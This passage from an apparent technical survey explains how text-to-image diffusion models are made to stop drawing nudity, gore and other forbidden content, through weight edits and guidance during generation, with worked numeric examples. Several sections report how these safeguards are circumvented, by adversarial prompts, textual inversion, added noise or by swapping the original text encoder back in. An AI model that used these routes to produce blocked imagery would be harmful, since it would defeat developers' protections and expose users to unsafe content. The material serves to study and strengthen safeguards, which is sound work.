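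The developer might respond by adding "dressing a wound" to the preserved list. Two numbers must then meet three constraints, so the formula gives a compromise, $W=(0.18,\,1.24)$.

| Concept | Original output | After the first edit | With "dressing a wound" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gore" (erased) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| "hospital" (preserved) | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| "dressing a wound" | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.10 |

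Most of the phrase's output comes back, but so does some of the gore, and "hospital" shifts from its old value. Real text vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which makes it easier to meet such demands together. Still, the closer a permitted concept is to a forbidden one, the harder it is to erase the forbidden concept while keeping the permitted one.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, so Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues add every coordinate direction to the preserved list, usually with a small weight $\lambda$. These directions include the forbidden one. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses UCE with $\lambda=0.5$, which in the small example would leave "gore" at a third of its original output instead of zero. This remainder shrinks as the text vectors get longer.

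Later methods keep the closed-form update and try to extend it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE can precisely remove up to 100 concepts, and EMCID can handle more than 1,000 edits at once. MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters through a formula, so it is slower than UCE. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies the closed-form update repeatedly and returns a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

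### Training against adversarial prompts

ESD and UCE work from the name of the concept, and a prompt that avoids the name may still reach it. AdvUnlearn, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, lets an attacker look for such prompts while the edit is still under way. In each round the attacker solves

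$$c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the forbidden concept and $c'$ may differ from it only slightly. The result is a prompt that makes the edited model behave as the original did when someone asked for the forbidden thing outright. In practice the attacker places one extra vector before the prompt and adjusts it 30 times. The defender then updates the weights to reduce

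$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{c\in P}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ESD loss, applied to the attacker's prompt instead of the concept's name. The second is the preservation constraint. After 1,000 rounds, the model should resist many prompts that nobody listed in advance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the preservation term was essential. Without it, the model resisted attacks better than ESD but drew ordinary scenes much worse. They then built a list of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, and used five of them in each round. This restored image quality but lost most of the resistance. They achieved both good images and strong resistance only when they edited the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The text encoder edit still needed the preserved prompts, because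 plain ESD on the text encoder had blocked nearly all attacks but ruined the pictures, with an FID of 59 against 17 for the original model.

If the attacker makes one adjustment instead of 30, each round takes 12 seconds instead of 79, but the edit is somewhat weaker. RECE, also from 2024, alternates attacks and edits in the same way but computes the edits with a closed-form solution. It edits the value matrices, derives a text vector that still retrieves the erased concept, adds that vector to the forbidden list and solves for the edit again.

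### Changing the text encoder

The text encoder is an attractive place to edit because it processes every word of the prompt, has fewer weights than the denoiser and trains faster. An edited encoder can also be used in several models, provided they were built around the same original encoder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved their encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5, where it worked about as well. It was less effective in DreamShaper, a customised model, where most attacks still succeeded. If a model's weights are open, however, users can remove the safeguard by swapping the original encoder back in.

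TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), from Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), is a recent method of this type. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden content, such as "a topless woman in garden" and its permitted counterpart, or anchor, "a woman in summer dress in garden". For nudity, a language model wrote 50 forbidden prompts with five anchors each, making 250 pairs. Training alternates between a discriminator and the text encoder. The discriminator learns to classify the encoder's token vectors as coming from a forbidden prompt or an anchor, while the encoder learns to produce vectors for forbidden prompts that the discriminator classifies as anchors. A preservation loss keeps each anchor's vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as in the original encoder. Without that loss, the encoder could also make the two kinds of prompt hard to distinguish by moving the anchors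 towards the forbidden prompts.

Farashah and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a forbidden prompt produces a forbidden picture, and $R_a$ the same probability for a harmless prompt. Then

$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable class can find between the two kinds of prompt. Suppose that the best classifier answers "forbidden" for 90% of forbidden prompts and 10% of harmless ones. The gap is 0.8, and the bound promises very little. If training brings those figures to 52% and 48%, forbidden prompts can produce forbidden pictures at most four percentage points more often than harmless prompts do.

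The bound applies to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the forbidden prompts used to calculate it. An attacker can write prompts unlike any of these, so the bound can't guarantee safety against attacks, and evidence of that safety has to come from experiments. In experiments by Farashah and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA withstood attacks about as well as AdvUnlearn. TEA took five seconds to train, while AdvUnlearn needs hours. They also checked that the edited encoder had not made all prompts look alike. After the edit, a simple classifier was worse at telling forbidden prompts from their anchors, but it still separated forbidden prompts from unrelated COCO captions almost perfectly.

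### Edits for FLUX-type models

The older editing methods work on only some newer generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, including some autoregressive ones, but rules out MACE for autoregressive models because MACE depends on denoising schedules. FLUX.1 has no linear cross-attention projections, and beyond its first layer it has no fixed vector for "gore" that could be used in UCE's formula.

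For ESD the sources disagree. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, because that model uses a flow-matching scheduler, the routine that controls the generation steps. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which is about flow-matching models, nevertheless lists ESD among its baselines. The mathematics favours compatibility. The velocity that a rectified-flow network predicts, $v=\epsilon-x$, equals $(\epsilon-z_t)/(1-t)$, and therefore

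$$v(c)-v(\varnothing)=\frac{\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)}{1-t}$$

The direction towards the concept is the same as before, apart from a factor that depends only on the time step, so a developer can subtract it from the velocity just as ESD subtracts it from the noise estimate. The obstacle is probably ESD's original code, which was written for the older kind of scheduler. Experiments are needed to show whether the edit works well on such a model.

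*FlowErase-RL* replaces the fixed target with a reward that the model learns to increase. EraseAnything (2025), as Farashah and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes attention layers inside the transformer, which ties the edit to one generator. TEA avoids this by editing the encoders and leaving the generator unchanged. Farashah and colleagues report that TEA cut the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 43% to 7%, and that the same edited encoders lowered the rate on FLUX.1 without further training. TEA is therefore the easiest of these edits to move between recent models, though the evidence is thin because it covers only two of them.

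### Choices that go wrong

Adding forbidden keywords can strengthen or weaken erasure, depending on the method and the concept. Chen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 against nudity using either the single word "nudity" or the list "nudity, sex, seductive, genitalia". On I2P, the longer list raised UCE's erasure proportion from 49% to 65%, but lowered ESD-u's from 72% to 64% and AdvUnlearn's from 82% to 72%. UCE can give each keyword its own term in the equation, whereas the longer list may pull the other two methods in several directions at once. For violence, however, AdvUnlearn did much better with five keywords than with two. These differences are a reason to test each candidate list with the method that will use it.

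The problem was worse when one list covered nudity, violence and horror together. With all fourteen keywords, ESD-u removed only about 5% of unsafe images. This is partly because ESD-u has difficulty removing violence and horror, and it did poorly on them even when it targeted them separately.

The anchor determines what the edited model generates for a forbidden request. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD, which names no anchor, tends to produce something completely unrelated. When a method uses a broader concept as the anchor, the change spreads to neighbouring concepts. In the two-coordinate example, if "gore" is sent to a value $y$ instead of 0, the output for "dressing a wound" changes by $0.6\,(y-1)$. An anchor close to the forbidden concept therefore disturbs its neighbours less, but it also erases less. TEA's paired prompts are a sensible answer because each pair keeps the person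 and the garden and changes only the clothing.

Training on pictures adds a risk because the developer relies on the model to identify which part of a picture is forbidden. Chen and colleagues found that SalUn, which learns from unsafe images, came to associate the whole human body with nudity. It suppressed feet, armpits and bellies even more than the parts the developer wanted to erase.

Lists of concepts to preserve are often too short. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten artists with UCE, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep artists on neither list nearly unchanged. The list's contents also matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model remove any prompt related to the forbidden concept from their 243 prompts, so that erasing and preserving would not conflict. A list made that way protects photographs of everyday objects but not the region near the boundary,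 where the nurse and the soldier are. TEA's anchors lie much closer to the boundary and should protect it better, but only for the kinds of scene that the developer thought to pair.

These effects grow as more concepts are erased. UCE could erase 100 artists with little change to ordinary pictures, but at 500 the pictures degraded severely, with an FID of 72 against 14 for the original model. Each run preserved the rest of a list of 1,000 artists, so erasing more artists also meant preserving fewer, and the experiment can't fully separate the two causes. TEA has been tested on fewer concepts. As the number of erased celebrities rose from one to ten, the share of pictures in which a detector recognised the remaining celebrities fell from 90% to 83%.

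Edits made one after another can also interfere with each other. Suppose the developer in the small example decides a month later to erase "dressing a wound" as well, starting from the edited matrix $(0,1)$ and again preserving "hospital". The exact solution is $W=(-1.33,\,1)$. It meets the new target, but "gore", which the first edit had set to 0, now gives $-1.33$ because the second calculation did not include it. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* addresses this problem. A developer who expects to add concepts over time should at least keep the full list of concepts and solve for all of them each time.

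### Removed knowledge and blocked access

An edited model that no longer draws gore on request may still be able to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can work. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the request but leaves the model able to draw the concept, while destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to produce it whatever the request.

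UCE is designed to block access to a concept by changing how text becomes keys and values. It leaves the rest of the denoiser untouched, so the denoiser will still draw gore if the edited matrices turn another text vector into roughly the old keys and values for gore. In the small example, the old output for "gore" was 1, and any vector whose second coordinate is 1 still produces that output.

To find out how much of a concept remained after erasure, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and tried to bring them back. One test used textual inversion, which searches for a new text vector that makes the model draw the concept. In another, the original model ran the first five of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept,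 followed by the classifier's accuracy on unerased concepts.

| Edit | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Finishing the original's picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
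| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains the model towards the concept and then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them. All seven methods look about equally successful on plain prompts, but their results differ sharply on the other tests. The most resistant methods also do the most damage to everything else the model generates.

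No single test showed whether a concept had been erased. STEREO still suppressed the concept when the original model ran five steps, but the concept reappeared in 21% of pictures when that model ran ten. The task-vector method resisted textual inversion but could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. Lu and colleagues also added a little extra noise after each denoising step, without a specially written prompt. Keeping the best of several attempts, they recovered the concept from ESD-x in 31% of cases.

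Some of these results have other possible explanations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that textual inversion can teach a model to draw objects that weren't in its training data, so recovering an erased concept this way doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived. When the original model starts the picture, it supplies part of the layout before the edited model takes over. And if an edited model draws only half of all unrelated concepts recognisably, some of the apparent removal may be general damage. The extra-noise test is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived, because it gives the model no new information about the concept.

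Researchers have circumvented ESD, although Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues had claimed that a user couldn't do so even with access to the weights. Lu and colleagues recovered erased concepts by several routes, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues obtained nudity from an ESD-edited model with 73% of their adversarial prompts.

AdvUnlearn and TEA, which edit the text encoder, resist adversarial prompts far better than UCE. But both leave the denoiser unchanged, so it retains everything it learned about the forbidden concept. Blocking prompts this well may be enough for a hosted service where users can only type, but it offers less protection where they can upload a picture for the model to complete. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether TEA survives relearning, in which someone briefly trains the edited model to bring the concept back.

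### Cleaning the training data instead

Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning to make forbidden pictures, but the filter has to catch every one. In practice it misses many, and each new attempt requires expensive retraining. Stability AI used 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran it on the I2P prompts and counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Editing version 1.4 with ESD-u reduced the count to 134.

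Version 2.1 was trained on less strictly filtered data, and the benefit nearly vanished. Chen and colleagues compared it with version 1.4 on all three of their themes. It produced 9% fewer unsafe images on I2P, but 7% more on 4chan and 14% more on Template, with almost no difference on Lexica. Across the four sets, the reduction was 2%. The filter targeted explicit images, so it was unlikely to reduce violence or horror much, and violent images on Template rose by half. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder and may follow some prompts more closely, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filtering.

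## Steering the model while it generates

Inference guidance is easier to adjust than an edit to the weights. A developer can often forbid a new subject by adding a few words to a list, and can set a different guidance strength for each group of users.

Most guidance methods build on the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the denoiser's prediction with the user's prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is its prediction with no prompt. The unsafe direction is $\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing$, where $\epsilon_u$ is the prediction with a text that describes the unsafe concept.

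### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a text that names what the picture should not contain. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a common form, in which the program puts this text where classifier-free guidance has the empty prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_u+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)$$

Each step then moves away from the unsafe prediction instead of the unprompted one. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different form that keeps the empty prompt and subtracts a fixed share $w$ of the unsafe direction from the prompted prediction, giving $\epsilon_c-w\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)$.

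Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the first number measures how far a step moves the picture towards a hospital scene, and the second how far it moves towards gore. The unprompted prediction is $(0,0)$ and the unsafe concept's is $(0.2,1)$. A prompt for a bloody operation gives $(1,0.6)$. With a guidance scale of 7.5 and no safeguard, the result is $(7.5,4.5)$. Subtracting 0.6 of the unsafe direction gives

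$$7.5\,\big[(1,0.6)-0.6\,(0.2,1)\big]=(6.6,\,0)$$

The gore is gone and most of the hospital scene remains. Subtracting all of the unsafe direction gives $(6,-3)$, which overshoots. The step then pushes the picture away from gore even though none is left to remove, and this can distort skin, red cloth or anything else that resembles gore.

If the prompt for the nurse dressing a soldier's wound gives $(1,0.1)$, the share of 0.6 that suited the operation turns it into $(6.6,-3.75)$. This overshoots more than before, even though the request is permitted. *SafeCFG* (2024) identifies this as the general weakness of negative guidance, which applies the same strength to clean and unwanted concepts and so makes clean pictures worse. If the developer lowers the share to protect the nurse picture, more gore remains in the picture of the operation.

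### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to correct only the parts of a prediction that head towards the unsafe concept. Their method computes all three predictions at every step and combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,\big(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\odot(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s_m\nu$$

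The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the unsafe direction gets its own multiplier from $\mu$. For the number at position $i$, the multiplier is

$$\mu_i=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon_{c,i}-\epsilon_{u,i}|\big)&\text{if }\epsilon_{c,i}-\epsilon_{u,i}<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The original formula has a maximum, but its text describes a cap, which calls for a minimum. Yu and Moon (2025) restate the formula with the minimum in *SP-Guard*. The last term, $\nu$, is a running average of earlier corrections. It speeds up the correction where those corrections keep pointing the same way.

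| Setting | Range | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold $\lambda$ | 0 to 0.03 recommended | Corrects more of the numbers in the prediction |
| Strength $s_S$ | 100 to 3,000 recommended | Brings more of the multipliers up to the cap of 1 |
| Warm-up $\delta$ | A number of steps | Starts the correction later, so the composition changes less |
| Momentum $s_m$ | 0 to 1 | Adds more of the earlier corrections |

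Schramowski and colleagues supply four presets, from weak to maximum, because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. The default unsafe text lists twenty terms, including violence, suffering, bodily fluids, blood and weapons, so the nurse and the soldier are close to several of them.

At the recommended strengths, the multiplier is almost an on-off switch, because at a strength of 1,000 a difference of 0.001 already reaches the cap. In the bloody operation example, with a threshold of 0.01 and no momentum, the prompt's prediction minus the unsafe one is $(0.8,-0.4)$. The first number is above the threshold, so the hospital scene keeps its full value. The second is below it and gets the full correction, which gives $(7.5,-3)$. For the nurse, the same rule gives $(7.5,-6.75)$. The rule leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, but it pushes the permitted picture of the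 nurse away from gore harder than it pushes the forbidden picture of the operation.

Yu and Moon criticise the rule because, before the cap applies, the correction grows with the difference between the prompt and the unsafe concept, so it is strongest where they have least in common. If a user types the unsafe text itself, every difference is zero and the correction disappears. The threshold test is also flawed because it compares signed numbers. If the unsafe prediction is $-1$ at some position and the prompt's prediction is $-0.6$, the difference is 0.4 and the rule makes no correction there, although the prompt is heading towards the unsafe concept.

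The cap also limits what the method can do with a very unsafe prompt. Yu and Moon show examples where the maximum preset spread its correction over most of the image and produced a different but equally unsafe picture.

Still, the method can suppress content that the prompt never mentions. Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries with prompts such as "japanese body". Over 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. A forbidden-word filter would not block such a prompt.

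Researchers disagree on whether Safe Latent Diffusion is better than a plain negative prompt. On adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, Yu and Moon found that its maximum preset let through less than half as many unsafe pictures as the negative prompt, while Choi and colleagues found that it let through more than three times as many. The likely reason is the wording of the text describing what to avoid. Choi and colleagues tested for nudity and used a negative prompt of seven terms, all about sex and nudity, while Yu and Moon compared methods that had to handle several harms at once.

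### Changing the text vectors

*SAFREE* (2024) changes the prompt's vectors before they reach the denoiser. It turns a list of unsafe terms into vectors and finds the subspace they span, which is the set of all directions that can be built by combining them. It then removes this whole subspace with the same kind of projection that removed a single direction in the earlier "gore" example. SAFREE applies the projection only to tokens that come close to the subspace, and then also adjusts the denoiser's features. Because most image generators read text vectors of some kind, its developers could also apply it to SDXL (a larger version of Stable Diffusion), Stable Diffusion 3 and video models.

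SAFREE chooses its correction without checking what the denoiser is drawing. Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), from Na and colleagues, uses the unfinished picture instead. At any step, the program can estimate the finished latent from the noisy one:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a known constant that says how much of the picture, as opposed to noise, is present at step $t$. A safety function $g$ scores this estimate, and the program moves the text vectors in the direction that raises the score:

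$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g(\hat x_0)$$

The denoiser then generates the image from the changed vectors. For nudity, $g$ is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, it is the negative CLIP score between the image and a text about violence. The step size $\rho$ sets the strength of each update. The method updates the vectors only when the score crosses a threshold. Another setting limits updates to a share of the steps, because each update requires a gradient through the denoiser and uses far more memory than ordinary generation.

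The program could instead change the noisy latent directly. Na and colleagues compared the two options on a problem with only two coordinates, for which they could calculate the correct answer. Changing the latent worked well when the safety score was proportional to the true probability of being safe. When the score ranked the points in the same order but was not proportional to that probability, changing the latent moved the samples away from the correct distribution. Changing the condition, which stands in for the text vectors, had a much smaller error. Real detectors resemble the second kind of score, since a confidence of 0.8 from NudeNet is not an 80% probability. This result supports STG's design, although a large network may behave differently.

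STG depends on its detector. If NudeNet misses a kind of nudity, the update won't target it, and a test that also uses NudeNet won't reveal the failure. Na and colleagues therefore repeated their nudity evaluation with a different classifier.

### Correcting the denoiser's path

Safe denoisers start from a split of the training pictures into a safe and an unsafe set. Suppose that $p$ is the probability that the current noisy picture came from an unsafe original. The ideal denoiser's estimate $D$ of the finished picture is then an average over both sets, $D=(1-p)D_{\text{safe}}+pD_{\text{unsafe}}$. Solving for the safe part gives

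$$D_{\text{safe}}=D+\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(D-D_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

This is negative guidance with a weight that changes as the picture forms. The weight is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.2, 9 when $p$ is 0.9, and zero when nothing suggests an unsafe original. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kim and colleagues, who proposed it for images in 2025 and extended it to flow-matching models in 2026 as Safety-Guided Flow. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that calculating the exact weight would require comparing the noisy picture with nearly the whole training set at every step, so practical versions have to approximate it.

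*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) also uses the odds $p/(1-p)$ as a weight, but here $p$ is the probability that the picture matches the negative prompt. Choi and colleagues object that this weight is unstable when $p$ is near 1, since raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. They also doubt that the probability is well defined for free text, since "not gore" could mean almost any picture.

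For rectified-flow models, *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) changes the predicted velocity using the gradient of an image classifier, such as a nudity detector. The flow equations scale this correction by $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is 1 for pure noise and 0 for the finished picture, so the factor falls from 9 at $t=0.9$ to 0.11 at $t=0.1$. Safe Latent Diffusion instead delays its correction until after the early warm-up steps to preserve the composition. This delay is reasonable when the unsafe part is a detail such as blood on a bandage, but a sexual pose may already be fixed by the time the warm-up ends.

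### Switching off features inside the denoiser

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a longer list in which most entries are zero. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) gives the encoding step as

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b)$$

where $x$ holds the activations at one layer and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$. Training reduces the error of this approximation while a further term encourages sparsity or stops entries from falling permanently silent. Many entries of $z$ then respond to something a person can recognise.

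*SAeUron* (2025) trains such a network on a diffusion model's activations and finds the entries linked to a forbidden concept. During generation, the program encodes the activations, disables those entries, decodes the result and passes it to the rest of the denoiser. Unlike a negative prompt, this method requires training before first use, and a developer who changes generators has to train a new autoencoder. The method also depends on how finely the entries divide up the content. If one entry responds to blood both on a battlefield and under a bandage, disabling it changes both pictures.

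### Why one fixed direction is not enough

A developer who uses SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion describes harm once and applies that description to every prompt. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examined whether a single description can work in the space of text vectors. They had a language model write 30 terms for each of seven harm categories, from harassment to violence, and encoded the terms with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder.

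They measured how many directions each set occupies with its effective rank. If $p_j$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

The effective rank is 1 when all the terms vary along a single line and 20 when they vary equally along twenty perpendicular lines. One category has an effective rank of about 22, and the seven categories pooled together have an effective rank of about 187. A projection that covers all seven therefore has to remove many directions.

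The exact figures need some caution because effective rank can't exceed the number of terms, which is 30 per category and 210 when pooled, so they partly reflect the length of the lists. The two figures are also inconsistent. By this formula, the pooled rank can exceed the sum of the separate ranks by at most six, because of differences between the category averages, so it should be no higher than about 160. Park and colleagues may have calculated one of the figures differently. Either way, the terms clearly don't cluster around a few shared directions.

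Other measurements support that conclusion. Park and colleagues calculated the overlap between the subspaces of different categories, which is 1 when two subspaces coincide. It averaged 0.028 for pairs of unsafe categories, 0.021 for unrelated harmless topics and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Unsafe categories such as "hate" and "self-harm" therefore overlap, on average, only slightly more than unrelated harmless topics do. When the researchers built a subspace from six categories, it covered the seventh much less well than those six, and adding directions did not close the gap.

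They also measured how close permitted terms come to the unsafe ones. A linear classifier, which draws one flat boundary between unsafe and ordinary harmless terms, caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms that were not in its training data. It flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms but 27% of safety-adjacent ones, from subjects such as combat sports, military history, medical emergencies and butchery. The safety-adjacent list includes "soldier", "bandage" and "wound care", but also tame entries such as "kitchen" and "camera crew", so the rate for terms that are close to harm is probably higher than 27%.

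An example with three coordinates shows why choosing a better direction can't solve both problems. In this example, "gore" is at $(1,0,0)$ and "nudity" is at $(0,1,0)$. Two permitted neighbours are "dressing a wound" at $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and "life-drawing class" at $(0,0.6,0.8)$. The table gives the share of each vector's squared length that a projection removes.

| Directions removed | "gore" | "nudity" | "dressing a wound" | "life-drawing class" |
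|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, halfway between gore and nudity | 50% | 50% | 18% | 18% |
| Both gore and nudity | 100% | 100% | 36% | 36% |

Removing the single direction leaves half of each harm in place. Removing both directions eliminates the harms but doubles the damage to neighbouring permitted concepts. Each further harm would require removing another direction, which has its own neighbouring permitted concepts. A fixed projection applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it can't remove gore from one prompt and leave the same component in another.

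Park and colleagues call this the coverage–selectivity trade-off. When they projected real text vectors away from the pooled unsafe subspace, unsafe terms changed most, safety-adjacent terms next and ordinary terms least. Removing more directions increased the damage. The order was the same with two other text encoders. However, they tested only text vectors, and only for single terms and short phrases. The results apply directly to projections such as SAFREE's, but only by analogy to Safe Latent Diffusion, which works on the denoiser's predictions.

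### Harms that pull in different directions

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found a related problem in the denoiser's predictions. They ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different unsafe texts and measured the share of harmful pictures.

| Unsafe text | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguard) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
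| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, guidance against sexual content worked almost perfectly, while guidance against hate gave worse results than no safeguard. Listing every harm category in the guidance lost most of the benefit. A developer who adds terms to be thorough may therefore weaken the existing protection.

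The two-number example can reproduce both effects. Suppose another harm has the direction $(0.6,-0.8)$, which points away from gore. Subtracting it from the bloody operation gives $(3,10.5)$, with more than twice the gore of the unguarded result. If a pooled text produces the average of the two unsafe directions, $(0.4,0.1)$, subtracting that average gives $(4.5,3.75)$, which keeps most of the gore and weakens the hospital scene by two fifths.

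Pooling harms in one unsafe text weakened protection much less for violent prompts. Every unsafe text reduced the share of violent pictures, and the one listing all categories still brought it down to 13.6%. Kil and colleagues also got mixed results with the maximum preset of Safe Latent Diffusion. When they replaced a separate unsafe text for each harm with one text for all seven, the safety rate on sexual prompts fell from 87% to 78%, but on shocking content it rose from 27% to 43%. Pooling is therefore a risk, and developers should test its effect on each harm.

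Xiang, Hong and colleagues respond with Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), which can be added to Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. At each step, CASG compares the direction of the prompt with the unsafe direction of every category and corrects only for the category that matches best. They choose the category at every step, rather than classifying the prompt once at the start, because the relations between the categories' directions change as the picture forms. Correcting for a single category may be a weakness when a picture is both sexual and violent, since CASG corrects only one of the two at any step.

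### Matching the correction to the prompt

Yu and Moon's method, SP-Guard, sets the strength of its correction according to the prompt. It makes no correction during the first ten of 50 steps. Over those ten steps, it averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's direction and each unsafe concept's direction, and the highest average becomes the prompt's risk score. In the earlier example, the similarity is 0.67 for the bloody operation and 0.29 for the nurse, so the nurse's picture would get less than half as much correction as the operation's.

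From then on, the program multiplies the correction by this score. It also applies the correction only to the tenth of the numbers in the unsafe direction with the largest absolute values, which avoids the sign problem in Safe Latent Diffusion. A further multiplier starts at 4 and later drops to 1, because strong guidance near the end can leave visible artefacts. In Yu and Moon's tests, SP-Guard changed pictures less than Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum preset, but it let slightly more unsafe content through on three of four sets of unsafe prompts.

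Choi and colleagues' Concept Removal Guidance decides at every step whether any correction is needed. Their estimate of how strongly the unsafe concept is present rests on a comparison of two distances:

$$\lVert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u\rVert^2$$

The result is positive when the prompt's prediction is closer to the unsafe prediction than to the unprompted one. Choi and colleagues derive it from the expected log-probability that the finished picture shows the concept. The full score adds up the evidence from earlier steps and gives extra weight to the current estimate of the finished picture. If the score is below a threshold, the program leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise, it uses a formula to directly calculate and apply the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold.

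For the bloody operation, the two distances are 1.36 and 0.80, a difference of 0.56. For the nurse, the difference is $1.01-1.45=-0.44$. If the threshold is zero and we count only this step, the nurse's picture doesn't change. The operation loses 0.27 of the unsafe direction, which leaves $(7.1,2.5)$ after guidance. That is still a fair amount of gore, and in practice Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor above 1. The factor applies only above the threshold, so it doesn't affect the nurse.

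Choi and colleagues warn that subtle prompts, or prompts written to evade the safeguard, may still get past it. The method also depends on a well-chosen negative prompt, which is hard to write when users can ask for anything. Its score only estimates whether the named concept is present, not whether the picture is harmful. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that earlier guidance methods tie too many parts of the process together, so it also makes the correction depend on the state of the picture at each step.

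### Moving towards a permitted counterpart

The methods so far push the picture away from harm without saying what it should show instead. Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation (CALM), from Park and colleagues, stores pairs of unsafe and harmless terms, much as TEA's training prompts pair a forbidden scene with a permitted one. For each pair, the program calculates

$$m=\cos(\text{prompt},\text{unsafe term})-\cos(\text{prompt},\text{harmless term})$$

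The program combines these margins into a score for each harm category and keeps at most three categories with a positive score. If no category has a positive score, it leaves the picture unchanged. Otherwise, it finds the tokens on the unsafe side of the boundary for a chosen category and moves each one just far enough to reach the permitted side.

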